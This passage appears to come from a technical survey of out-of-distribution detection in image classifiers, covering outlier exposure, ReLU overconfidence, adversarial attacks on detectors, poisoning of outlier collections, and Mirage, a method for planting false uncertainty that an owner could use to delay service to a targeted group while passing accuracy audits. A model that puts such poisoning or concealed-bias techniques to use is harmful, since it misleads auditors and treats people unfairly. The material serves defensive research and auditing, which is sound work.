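Even without a shortcut, the penalty doesn't directly control predictions in regions that contain neither familiar data nor training outliers. Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks become confident in the most distant of these regions.

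A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within region $l$, every unit is either on or off throughout, so the logits are a linear function plus a constant, $f(x)=V^l x+a^l$. Each class has its own row in the matrix $V^l$. The theorem assumes that no region has two identical rows. Then for almost every input $x$, there is a class $k$ whose probability approaches one as $x$ is multiplied by a larger and larger number $\alpha$:

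$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_{j}e^{f_j(\alpha x)}}=1$$

The proof has two steps. First, the points $\alpha x$ form a straight line out from the origin. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can't re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one of them.

In that last region, each logit is $\alpha\langle v_k,x\rangle+a_k$, where $v_k$ is the row for class $k$ and $\langle v_k,x\rangle$ is its inner product with the input. As $\alpha$ grows, the logit of the class with the largest product increases its lead over every other logit linearly, so that class's softmax probability approaches 1. Ties for the largest product occur only for a negligible set of inputs.

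For example, if the three logits are $0.5\alpha$, $0.3\alpha+1$ and $0.1\alpha+2$, the top probability is 66.5% at $\alpha=10$, 95.0% at $\alpha=20$ and 99.99% at $\alpha=50$.

Adding outliers doesn't solve this, because any finite set of them extends only a finite distance. Suppose a two-class network has an outlier at $\alpha=10$, in the last region on its line, where the two logits differ by $0.01\alpha$. The top probability at the outlier is 52.5%, and the penalty is only about 0.001 above its minimum. With the same weights, the top probability at $\alpha=1{,}000$ is 99.995%. Avoiding this would require the two rows of the matrix that maps inputs to logits in that region to be exactly equal. This can happen if every unit in the last hidden layer is off, but Hein and colleagues consider identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network and know of no way to enforce them.

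If the logits are divided by a fixed temperature, the model still becomes confident on unfamiliar inputs, only farther from the training data. Adding a "none of these" class doesn't prevent this either, because it only adds one more row to the weight matrix, and a known class's row can still have the largest product in many directions.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues therefore tested how much of the effect remains. They multiplied 10,000 images of random noise by increasing factors until the network was 99.9% confident, then clipped the pixel values back to the valid range. They compared ordinary networks with networks trained to have low confidence on noise images and on the nearby points where a search found the highest confidence.

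| | MNIST | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median factor, ordinary | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Median factor, penalised | $3\times10^{15}$ | 49.8 | 45.3 | 9.9 |
| Over 95% confident after clipping, ordinary | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Over 95% confident after clipping, penalised | 0.0% | 50.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

Ordinary networks were confident on nearly all the clipped images, which are valid inputs. At the median factor for CIFAR-10, clipping sets about 88% of the pixel values to the maximum, so these images are mostly white. The penalty helped a great deal within the valid range, except on house numbers. Outside that range, every network still became confident at some factor, as the theorem predicts. For CIFAR-100, the penalty didn't raise the median factor.

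### Building the density ratio into the model

Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change of architecture could fix the problem completely. Meinke and Hein (2019) made such a change in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* and called the method Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU). CCU computes its output using the formula for the ideal OE prediction, with $\lambda$ in place of the penalty weight. An ordinary neural classifier supplies the class probabilities, and two mixtures of 100 Gaussians each estimate the densities, one for the ID data and one for the outliers. All three models train together.

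The guarantee holds because training keeps every outlier Gaussian at least twice as wide as the widest in-distribution Gaussian. A narrow Gaussian falls off faster than a wide one, so the outlier density always dominates far from the data, whatever the neural classifier outputs.

Take one input variable, ten classes and $\lambda=1$. The ID Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1, the outlier Gaussian has a standard deviation of 2, and both have the same centre. Even if the neural classifier is completely certain, the model's confidence is:

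| Distance from the centre | ID density ÷ outlier density | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 38% |
| 4 | 0.005 | 10.4% |
| 6 | 0.000003 | 10.0% |

Confidence falls much more sharply when there are many variables. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical sample from the narrow Gaussian is about 55 standard deviations from the centre, and the two densities cross at about 75. Confidence is almost unaffected at 55 standard deviations, and the predictions become nearly uniform soon after 75.

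For any chosen $\epsilon$, Meinke and Hein give a distance from the training data beyond which they prove that no class has a probability above $(1+\epsilon)/K$. They also prove an upper limit on confidence throughout a ball around any chosen input. The limit depends on the ratio of the highest possible ID density in the ball to the lowest possible outlier density there. To certify that a ten-class model's confidence stays below 11%, this ratio must be at most about 1 to 89.

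They certified balls like this around 200 noise images for each of five datasets. For every noise image, a search inside the ball found a point where an OE network's confidence exceeded its median confidence on familiar images, although OE had detected unaltered uniform noise with an AUROC of at least 97.6%.

The guarantee does little for unfamiliar inputs close to the data. These are AUROC figures from the ordinary detection tests, with 80 Million Tiny Images as the outliers for OE and CCU:

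| ID data | OOD data | Ordinary | OE | CCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 89.2 | 95.8 | 92.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.3 | 95.3 | 94.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.6 | 81.6 | 80.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Smoothed noise | 73.4 | 86.9 | 94.6 |

CCU was slightly worse than OE on the three near-OOD pairs. Its densities measure distance between pixel values (adjusted for how the training images vary), and a photograph of a new object can be very close to a photograph of a known one by that measure. Meinke and Hein report no loss of accuracy, but on CIFAR-100 the error was 25.9% for CCU, 24.7% for OE and 23.3% for an ordinary network.

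### Features that miss the difference

A network can also map an unfamiliar input to a well-covered part of feature space because it has discarded whatever made the input unfamiliar. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) study one form of this, which they call domain-sensitivity collapse, in classifiers trained only on images from a single visual domain, such as microscope slides of tissue or satellite photographs.

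All the classes in such a dataset share the features that distinguish a slide from a street scene. Those features don't help to predict the class, so the task loss gives the network no reason to keep them. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model. Let $x=y\,a+s$, where the class $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, $a$ is the direction that separates the classes, and $s$ is variation unrelated to the class. The network computes features $z=Ax$ and minimises

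$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+e^{-y\,w^\top Ax})\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\big(\|w\|^2+\|A\|_F^2\big)$$

Any part of $A$ that responds to directions perpendicular to $a$ makes the second term larger without helping to predict $y$, so the best $A$ does not respond to those directions. An input that differs from the training data only in such a direction, no matter how much, gets the same features and confidence as a familiar one.

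Real networks don't collapse this completely. Yang and colleagues measured the effective rank of the features, which is roughly the number of directions they use. If five directions each account for a fifth of the variance, the effective rank is 5. A ResNet-50 network has 2,048 features, but on six of the eight datasets its effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. The other two datasets were photographs of rocks and of waste, where images within a class vary a lot.

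Training removes some, but not all, of the information that helps detection. Averaged over the eight datasets, at the threshold that catches 95% of images from other domains, MSP wrongly flagged 51.3% of familiar images, compared with 25.6% for Mahalanobis distance in the same network's feature space. The Mahalanobis result is better than the theory by Yang and colleagues would suggest, since they argue that both kinds of score should fail. On most of the datasets, images from other domains still had more energy outside the main class directions than familiar images did.

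One remedy uses DINOv2, a large vision model pretrained on many kinds of image. It removes from DINOv2's features the directions that separate the task's classes, then trains the classifier to predict what remains through an extra output, which is discarded after training. This reduced the share of familiar images wrongly flagged to 13.9% with Mahalanobis distance and 42.2% with MSP. When the outliers were new classes from the same domain, the share with Mahalanobis distance fell only from 70.1% to 59.1%. DINOv2 alone wrongly flagged 1.1% of familiar images when the outliers came from other domains, but 81.2% when they were new classes from the same domain.

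Yang and colleagues didn't include outlier exposure in these comparisons. In principle, training on outliers from another domain could encourage the network to keep some of the missing features, but only those that separate the chosen outliers from the in-distribution data. If colour is enough to distinguish tissue slides from holiday photographs, the penalty doesn't encourage the network to learn the texture that would distinguish a slide from another pink image.

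A misleading background causes the opposite problem, because the network relies on a feature it should ignore. *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024), an earlier version of the ASCOOD paper, calls an input a spurious outlier if its object is new but its surroundings are familiar, like the lake without a waterbird.

Suppose a bird classifier adds 4 to the "waterbird" logit when it detects water and 1 when it detects the shape of a waterbird, while the "landbird" logit stays at zero. It then gives a lake with no bird a 98% probability of "waterbird". Training outliers with neither water nor birds already get a uniform prediction, so the penalty has zero gradient on them and doesn't change the weight on water.

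Measuring distance in feature space doesn't solve this either. On the Waterbirds dataset, Regmi measured an AUROC of 90.7% for Mahalanobis distance when both object and background were new, but only 73.8% for spurious outliers. The most direct remedy is to train on outliers that keep the background but not the object, as ASCOOD does.

### Do classifiers answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these failures follow from using a classifier at all. A classifier's uncertainty is about which known label fits an input, not whether the input came from a different distribution. A model trained only to tell cars from trucks doesn't need to learn how either differs from a dog.

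In a test of this example with CIFAR-10 images, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with high confidence, about the same as for real trucks. In another test, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks mapped dogs and cats to almost the same part of feature space. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%.

The problem persists with many more classes. Networks trained on ImageNet were about as good as guessing at detecting that pictures of striped textures were unfamiliar. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, MSP also accepted an average of 66.5% of outliers across 14 networks and three sets of outliers.

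Familiar images can also be mistaken for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label fits, and the networks were unusually uncertain about these photographs. Several scores distinguished them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar images and outliers to estimate how much error would remain whatever score was used. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the classifier's error was more than 5% on the hardest outliers. They call this error irreducible, but it is only a limit for linear classifiers, and a nonlinear one might do better.

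The language example is weaker. A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another accepted about 95% of sentence pairs based on image captions. Those pairs have the same three possible labels as the training data, so accepting one is a mistake only if the model labels it wrongly.

They object to outlier exposure (OE) because the model's outputs still include only the known classes, and because the features that separate one set of outliers from in-distribution data often don't separate another. In their test on CIFAR-10, OE improved detection on most sets of new classes but not on handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy by more than ten points on images that show the known classes in a different form, such as corrupted photographs or photographs from other collections.

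The loss of accuracy is serious, but it doesn't follow from the uniform target itself. With unlimited data, that target lowers confidence without changing the most likely class. Li and colleagues used twice as many outliers as familiar images in each training step, which may have contributed to the loss. The outliers also include images from ImageNet, and so do two of the three test collections, STL-10 and CINIC-10. If the network had learned to treat some trait of ImageNet images as a sign of an outlier, it would have become uncertain about valid images with that trait.

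They also tested adding a "none of these" class. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class but often failed to assign hamsters and mice to it, which are more like the known classes.

Li and colleagues say a detector should estimate an input's density among outliers divided by its density among familiar data. One reply to the objection is that training with outliers does estimate this ratio, as Bitterwolf's group shows, although Outlier Exposure (OE) mixes it with class confidence. The objection is therefore strongest against classifiers trained without outliers. How well classifiers trained with outliers work depends on whether a ratio learned from one set of outliers ranks new ones correctly.

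A one-dimensional example by Li and colleagues can be extended to show when it does. Familiar data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and real outliers follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. In the original example, a perfect model of the familiar data alone isn't the best detector, because it treats a familiar value of −2 as just as strange as an outlier at 2. The table compares that model with the ideal density ratios for several choices of training outliers, which also have a standard deviation of 1.

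| Training outliers | Inputs with the highest outlier score | AUROC on real outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 2 | Large positive | 92.1% |
| Mean 1 | Large positive | 92.1% |
| Half mean 2, half mean −2 | Far from 0 on either side | 85.5% |
| None, familiar density only | Far from 0 on either side | 85.5% |
| Mean −2 | Large negative | 7.9% |

The training outliers don't have to match the real ones. Training outliers with a mean of 1 give the best possible result because they differ from familiar data in the same direction as the real outliers. Training outliers on the opposite side give far worse results than using none. Covering both sides avoids that failure but lowers the result by 6.6 points.

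In a narrow setting, such as a clinic where most unfamiliar scans come from a few known machines or conditions, a developer can probably collect outliers that differ in the right direction. Li and colleagues doubt this is possible for tasks like driving, where the next unfamiliar object may not resemble any earlier one. Ratios from relevant outliers may therefore be good enough for many practical systems, even if they don't answer the general question.

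### Checks that expose each failure

Each failure can go unnoticed if a developer looks only at the penalty or at new examples from the training outliers' own source. The following tests are more revealing:

| Failure | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut through the source | Keep whole types and sources of outlier out of training | AUROC much lower than on new images from the training source |
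| Shortcut through processing | Process familiar inputs the way the outliers were processed | Confidence collapses on valid inputs |
| Confidence in uncovered regions | Scale up noise images and clip them to the valid range | Many predictions above 95% |
| Missing features | Train a linear classifier on frozen features to find a held-out outlier type | AUROC close to 50% |
| Reliance on background | Erase the object and keep the surroundings | Confidence hardly changes |
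| Ambiguity mistaken for unfamiliarity | Compare outliers with familiar inputs that fit several labels | AUROC well below the overall figure |
| Lost generalisation | Measure accuracy on valid but altered inputs, with and without the penalty | Accuracy falls |

The first test needs more than a random split of the outliers. If a developer collects outliers from five websites and holds out a random tenth of the images, those images still share each site's cropping and compression with the training images. Training without one website at a time removes that site's cues, and training without one kind of object at a time tests whether the model can detect outliers with new content.

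Before training the main model, a developer can test whether differences in processing give away which dataset an input came from. The test uses a very small classifier that is given only sharpness, brightness and compression for images, or only length and punctuation for text. If there are no such cues, it should distinguish in-distribution data from outliers little better than guessing would. If it separates them easily, a large network can use the same cue. The developer can then apply the same resizing, cropping and compression to both image datasets and repeat the test to check whether the cue is gone.

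When detection is poor, the linear classifier can help the developer choose a remedy. If the classifier easily detects the held-out outliers but MSP doesn't, the features contain the information, and a different score or a separate output may be enough. If the classifier also fails, the developer probably needs to change the features, using other training outliers or broader pretraining.

Held-out outliers are no longer a fair test once a developer has used them to choose the penalty weight, the score or the next batch of training outliers. The final measurement needs a type of outlier that the developer did not use for any of those choices.

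## Do the penalties hold up against an attacker?

Most of the earlier tests used inputs that weren't designed to fool the model, but an attacker can search for the inputs on which it does worst. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with OE, and its AUROC averaged 96.6% over six test sets. They then altered the outliers to fool the classifier, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The average fell to 1.0%, which means the network scored the altered outliers as more familiar than nearly all the real CIFAR-10 images.

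### What an attacker can change

Three threats matter for these penalties:

- **Altered outliers.** The attacker changes an OOD input slightly so that the model becomes confident about it. If a car slows down when its camera detects something unfamiliar, such as fog, this attack keeps it at full speed.
- **Altered familiar inputs.** The attacker changes an ID input slightly so that the model rejects it.
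- **Tampered training outliers.** The attacker adds or removes examples before training, which changes where the penalty lowers confidence.

A threat model specifies how much the attacker may change the image and what the attacker knows. The limit on the change, $\epsilon$, usually applies to each pixel value separately. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute the gradient of the detection score, which shows how changing each pixel affects the score. The standard test, projected gradient descent, moves the image in many small steps along that gradient and returns it to the allowed range after each step. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights.

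### Why low confidence at an outlier isn't enough

The penalty depends only on the network's prediction at the outlier itself. Suppose the prediction there is exactly uniform over ten classes, so the penalty is at its minimum. Near that point, let one logit change by $w\cdot\delta$ when the image changes by $\delta$, while the others stay constant. The largest change in the logit that an attacker can cause is

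$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} w\cdot\delta=\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values. If every $|w_i|$ is 0.05 and $\epsilon$ is 8/255, the logit can rise by 4.8, which raises the top probability from 10% to 93%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the logit by about 0.09, for a top probability of 11%. A developer who tests the network with random noise would therefore see almost nothing wrong.

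Hein and colleagues found that networks they had trained for low confidence on noise images still had high confidence on inputs close to those images.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small network and points in a plane. Two square regions contain the known classes and two contain outliers, with enough space between them for a network to handle every allowed change correctly. OE separated the unaltered points perfectly, but small changes could move some of them across the boundary. Training on altered versions of only the familiar points or only the outliers protected just the regions those points came from, so the network needed both to protect all four.

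### Training on altered inputs

The remedy in Hein's paper is adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET). It replaces the penalty at an outlier $z$ with the highest penalty that a search can find nearby:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\max_k\log p_k(u)\Big]$$

Hein and colleagues used noise images as outliers and set $\epsilon$ to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, about ten times the limit in the HALO tests. Such a large value is safe with noise, since a changed noise image still looks nothing like a real one. With photographs as outliers, the search might reach familiar images, as DAL's worst-case search can. The search took 40 steps per batch, so training takes much more computation than it does with OE. Hein and colleagues report that test error stayed close to that of ordinary training. ACET gives no guarantee, because the search may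 miss the worst point.

ATOM, a 2021 method, adds a "none of these" class and alters some of the training outliers to make them harder to detect. Like ACET, it leaves the familiar images unaltered. ALOE, from the same group, applies the worst-case search to both the familiar images and the outliers.

HALO also trains on both but separates the ordinary goal from the robust one. Its main terms are

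$$L_{\text{in}}=-\log p_y(x)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big[p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big]$$

$$L_{\text{out}}=\mathrm{KL}\big[p(x')\,\|\,u\big]+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big[p(x')\,\|\,p(x'+\delta)\big]$$

The first term in each line sets the prediction on the unaltered input. The second, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes changes in the prediction on nearby inputs. This term comes from TRADES, an adversarial training method for ordinary classifiers. HALO also trains on familiar images altered by twice the allowed amount, using labels from an ordinary classifier, so that the network stays sensitive to larger changes that should affect its answer.

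The table gives the mean of the AUROCs that Lyons Keenan and colleagues report separately for the six test sets. CIFAR-10 is the ID data and $\epsilon$ is 8/255.

| Method | Altered in training | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | Nothing | 96.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| ATOM | Outliers | 96.7 | 9.5 | 64.6 | 0.5 |
| TRADES | Familiar images | 72.0 | 57.6 | 60.5 | 46.1 |
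| ALOE | Both | 76.5 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 35.9 |
| HALO | Both | 91.1 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 61.8 |

ATOM kept OE's performance on unaltered images and protected outliers somewhat, but an attacker could still make it reject almost any familiar image. ALOE protected both outliers and familiar images, but performed 20 points worse when there was no attack. HALO reduced that drop to about five points.

TRADES did better than ALOE under every attack, although its loss has no term for outliers. This seems to conflict with the two-dimensional example, where protecting familiar points left outliers vulnerable. Perhaps a network whose output changes slowly around familiar photographs also changes slowly around unfamiliar ones.

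The second-best method after HALO was ATD, which trains a separate detector on the features of a robust classifier. ATD averaged 48.9% when both sides were attacked, but its 95.5% on handwritten digits raised that average. On the other five test sets, ATD averaged 39.6% and HALO averaged 58.8%.

A defence sometimes appears to work only because it makes the gradient useless to the attacker, and a different search then succeeds. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore also tried images made to fool another model and a search that needs no gradients. Both were somewhat weaker than the white-box attack. Increasing the white-box attack from 40 to 120 steps lowered HALO's AUROC by less than 0.1 points. These checks support the figures for this attack size, but they don't rule out a stronger attack by some other search.

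### Guaranteed limits on confidence

Certified methods compute an upper limit on confidence that holds for every allowed change, so the result doesn't depend on how well anyone searched. One way to do this is interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of each pixel and calculates the range of each unit's output, layer by layer. If it shows that logit $k$ can exceed logit $j$ by at most $d_{kj}$, then

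$$p_k\;\le\;\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ne k}e^{-d_{kj}}}$$

With ten classes and every $d_{kj}$ equal to 1, no allowed change can raise the confidence above 23%.

The limits are often wider than necessary because the calculation treats units as independent. If two units both equal $x$, which lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but the calculation gives a range from −1 to 1. These errors build up over many layers.

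GOOD, which Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein proposed in 2020, trains a classifier to make this upper limit small around its training outliers. The limits must stay tight for the whole classifier, which restricts its design and can reduce its accuracy. ProoD, which the same researchers proposed in 2022, largely avoids these drawbacks by certifying only a separate network that distinguishes ID data from outliers. It combines that network's output $s(x)$ with an ordinary classifier through the mixture formula for OE, much as CCU does with its densities. If $s$ is certified to stay below 0.05 around an outlier, a ten-class model's confidence there can't exceed $0.05+0.95/10$, or 14.5%, whatever the classifier outputs.

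Each guarantee limits the model's confidence only for changes up to a stated size around a particular input. For a new outlier, that limit may be too high to be useful. Limiting confidence around outliers also doesn't stop an attacker from lowering the model's confidence on a familiar image.

### Attacks on prior networks

*Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) tests prior networks against an attacker with a different goal. The attacker starts with a familiar image and tries to make the network give the wrong class without showing unusual uncertainty. Malinin and Gales measure the joint success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that both change the class and escape detection. They set the detection threshold so that this rate equals the share of unaltered images wrongly rejected. If every attack changes the class and the detector can do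 no better than guess, the rate is 50%.

The first attacks ignored the detector. Repeated-step attacks had joint success rates above 90% against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, so altered images usually looked more certain than real ones. The attacks still succeeded up to 80% of the time against a prior network trained with CIFAR-100 images as outliers. This agrees with the calculation above, since that network's outliers were all unaltered photographs. When the training outliers also included altered images, the joint success rate peaked at 15%, and the classification error was 8.2%, close to the ordinary network's 8.0%.

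The 2019 paper by Malinin and Gales, which introduced reverse-KL training, changed the target for altered images. The network should still give the right class, but with a wide Dirichlet. In their example settings with ten classes, the targets are:

| Image | Correct class | Each other class | Precision | Probability of correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 101 | 1 | 110 | 92% |
| Altered | 2 | 1 | 11 | 18% |

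They then attacked with full knowledge of the defence. They tried to swap the probabilities of the two most likely classes and leave the rest unchanged, so that the prediction would be wrong but just as certain. Each pixel value could change by up to 30 on the 255 scale. After 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10, the joint success rate was 0.25, compared with the maximum of 0.5 for both an undefended network and one with standard adversarial training. The defence helped less on CIFAR-100. If the same settings applied there, the two target precisions would be 200 and 101, so the model would have a much narrower gap to learn.

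The result shows that the attack now takes more computation, as Malinin and Gales also say. A rate of 0.25 is still poor for a working system, because it means rejecting a quarter of genuine images and accepting a quarter of attacks. The detector used mutual information, which depends on the precision, while the attack matched only the class probabilities. Malinin and Gales also tried matching the whole Dirichlet and found that attack harder to optimise and less effective, but a better search might change this. They tested only attacks that limit the change to each pixel.

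Later evidence is less favourable. Kopetzki and colleagues (2021) attacked several kinds of Dirichlet-based model in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* and concluded that the models' uncertainty was not a robust way to find wrong predictions, altered inputs or OOD inputs. Adversarial training helped only a little in their tests.

Wide Dirichlets on altered images also worsen one of the other threats, in which an attacker only wants the network to reject a valid image. The attacker can alter the image slightly, and the network's training then favours rejection. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises earlier detectors for treating altered familiar images as OOD, and uses adversarial training to keep the two apart. Whether rejection counts as success depends on how it affects the user. A bank might accept some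 extra checks, but a car that brakes whenever someone puts a sticker on a road sign is dangerous.

### Smoothing the score of an existing network

Retraining isn't always possible, so some defences change only the detection score. Kopetzki's group had more success with median smoothing than with adversarial training. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) builds on median smoothing. Its method, ROSS, makes 25 copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and computes a standard score for each copy, with high scores for familiar inputs. An attacker must move about half of the scores to move their median $m$.

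ROSS also uses the median distance $r$ of the scores from $m$, on the theory that scores vary more around unfamiliar inputs. With $t$ as the value that 95% of familiar inputs exceed, the final score is

$$\min(t,m)+\max(0,\,m-t)\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{r}\Big)$$

Suppose $t$ is 2, $m$ is 5 and $\lambda$ is 0.05. A stable input with $r=0.1$ scores 6.5, and an unstable one with $r=0.5$ scores 5.3. The bonus applies only above $t$, because some very unfamiliar inputs have low scores that hardly vary.

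The amount of noise sets the balance between ordinary and attacked performance. These are mean AUROC figures for CIFAR-10 with a score based on entropy and $\epsilon=8/255$:

| Noise (standard deviation) | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Outliers attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2 | 44.8 | 18.9 |
| 0.05 | 89.6 | 54.9 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 84.7 | 56.9 | 54.3 |
| 0.25 | 58.8 | 55.8 | 50.5 |

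At the recommended noise of 0.1, ROSS does slightly better than guessing under attack. Without smoothing, the same score had an AUROC of 26.0% when familiar images were attacked and 3.5% when outliers were. The stability bonus seems to matter less than the median. On unaltered CIFAR-100 images, the median alone had an AUROC of 69.9%, and with the bonus it had 69.8%.

Earlier methods that perturb the input protect mainly against attacks on one type of input, either familiar inputs or outliers. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) searches near each input for a lower score, because outliers' scores tend to fall further than those of familiar inputs. In the tests by Stoica and colleagues, the best version of this method had an AUROC of 54.1% when they attacked familiar CIFAR-10 images and 19.6% when they attacked outliers.

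The ROSS figures may be optimistic because the main attacks targeted the original score rather than the smoothed one that the detector uses. Stoica and colleagues also attacked ROSS directly and found this less effective, but they report that test only for CIFAR-10, with five noisy copies and half the maximum change.

HALO's AUROC was about 21 points higher than ROSS's under attacks on familiar images and 25 points higher under attacks on outliers, on the same six test sets and with the same type of network, attack size and kind of score. The two groups ran their attacks separately, so the comparison is only approximate. ROSS has the advantage of working on a network that is already trained, and on a graphics processor it raised the time per image only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds.

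Neither approach works well on CIFAR-100. ROSS stayed below 45% at the largest attack size even with only one side attacked. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that no method exceeded 50% when they attacked both sides. They say the number of classes doesn't fully explain the decline, and the cause remains unclear.

### Tampering with the training outliers

An attacker who can add examples to the outlier collection can do damage without altering any input later. As with accidental contamination, the damage is greatest when the added examples all come from one small group of familiar inputs. If the attacker fills 1% of the collection with examples of a group that makes up 0.1% of the ID data, then with ten classes and a penalty weight of 0.5, the model's ideal confidence on that group falls from 95% to 24%, while its average confidence barely changes. If the attacker instead removes one kind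 of outlier from the collection, the penalty no longer lowers confidence on that kind of input.

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a related attack by Lorenz and colleagues (2023), in which poisoned training data make a system hand many inputs to a fallback, such as a human reviewer. This can be expensive or overwhelm the staff.

To look for tampering, a developer can train an ordinary classifier without the outliers and compare its confidence with the penalised model's on each group in a trusted labelled dataset. If the penalised model is much less confident on one group, the developer has reason to inspect the outliers closest to that group. This check can't detect tampering that targets a group missing from the trusted data.

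### False uncertainty created by the model's owner

The owner of a model can misuse the same kind of penalty. A lender that doesn't want to serve certain applicants could train its model to be uncertain about them, then send them through a long manual review. Regulators would see few outright refusals, and the delays would look like caution.

Rabanser and colleagues built such a penalty, called Mirage, to show that this is practical. Outside a chosen region, training uses the ordinary task loss. Inside it, the loss is $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,t)$ with the target

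$$t_k=\frac{1-\eta}{K}+\eta\,\mathbf{1}[k=y]$$

The target is nearly uniform but gives the correct class $y$ the highest probability. With 20 classes and $\eta=0.15$, the correct class gets 19% and each other class gets 4%. The model remains accurate, so an audit that checks only accuracy finds nothing.

In one test, a classifier that sorts CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad groups was trained to be uncertain only about willow trees. Its accuracy on willows was 92.0% before this training and 92.2% after. In another test, a model was trained to be uncertain about applicants for home-improvement loans who were under 35 and had credit scores below 600. Its accuracy on this group was 93.6% before and 93.7% after.

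The audit looks for predictions that are right much more often than their confidence implies. It must also stop the owner from inventing confidence values, without making the owner reveal the model. For this it uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The audit has three steps:

1. The owner commits to one fixed model and proves that its predictions on a set of labelled reference examples really come from that model.
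2. The protocol groups the predictions by confidence.
3. The owner proves that the gap between average confidence and accuracy in every group is below a public limit.

The gap in the targeted confidence group was 58 percentage points for the willow model and 11 for the loan model. The smaller gap is much easier to confuse with ordinary miscalibration. A larger $\eta$ makes the manipulation harder to detect but also leaves the targets' confidence closer to everyone else's.

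The reference data must include enough people from the targeted group, and detection got worse as Rabanser and colleagues removed them. The time and communication needed for the proof are another limit. The proof took less than a second per example for tables of personal data, but an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per image for a large image network. At that rate, 1,000 reference images would take almost four days.

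A failed audit doesn't prove bad intent. OE lowers confidence on familiar inputs that resemble its training outliers, so an honest developer's model could fail too. A model can also pass and still lead to unfair treatment of a group. If a lender collects too little data about some applicants, its model may be uncertain and often wrong about them, and it could pass because its confidence matches its accuracy.
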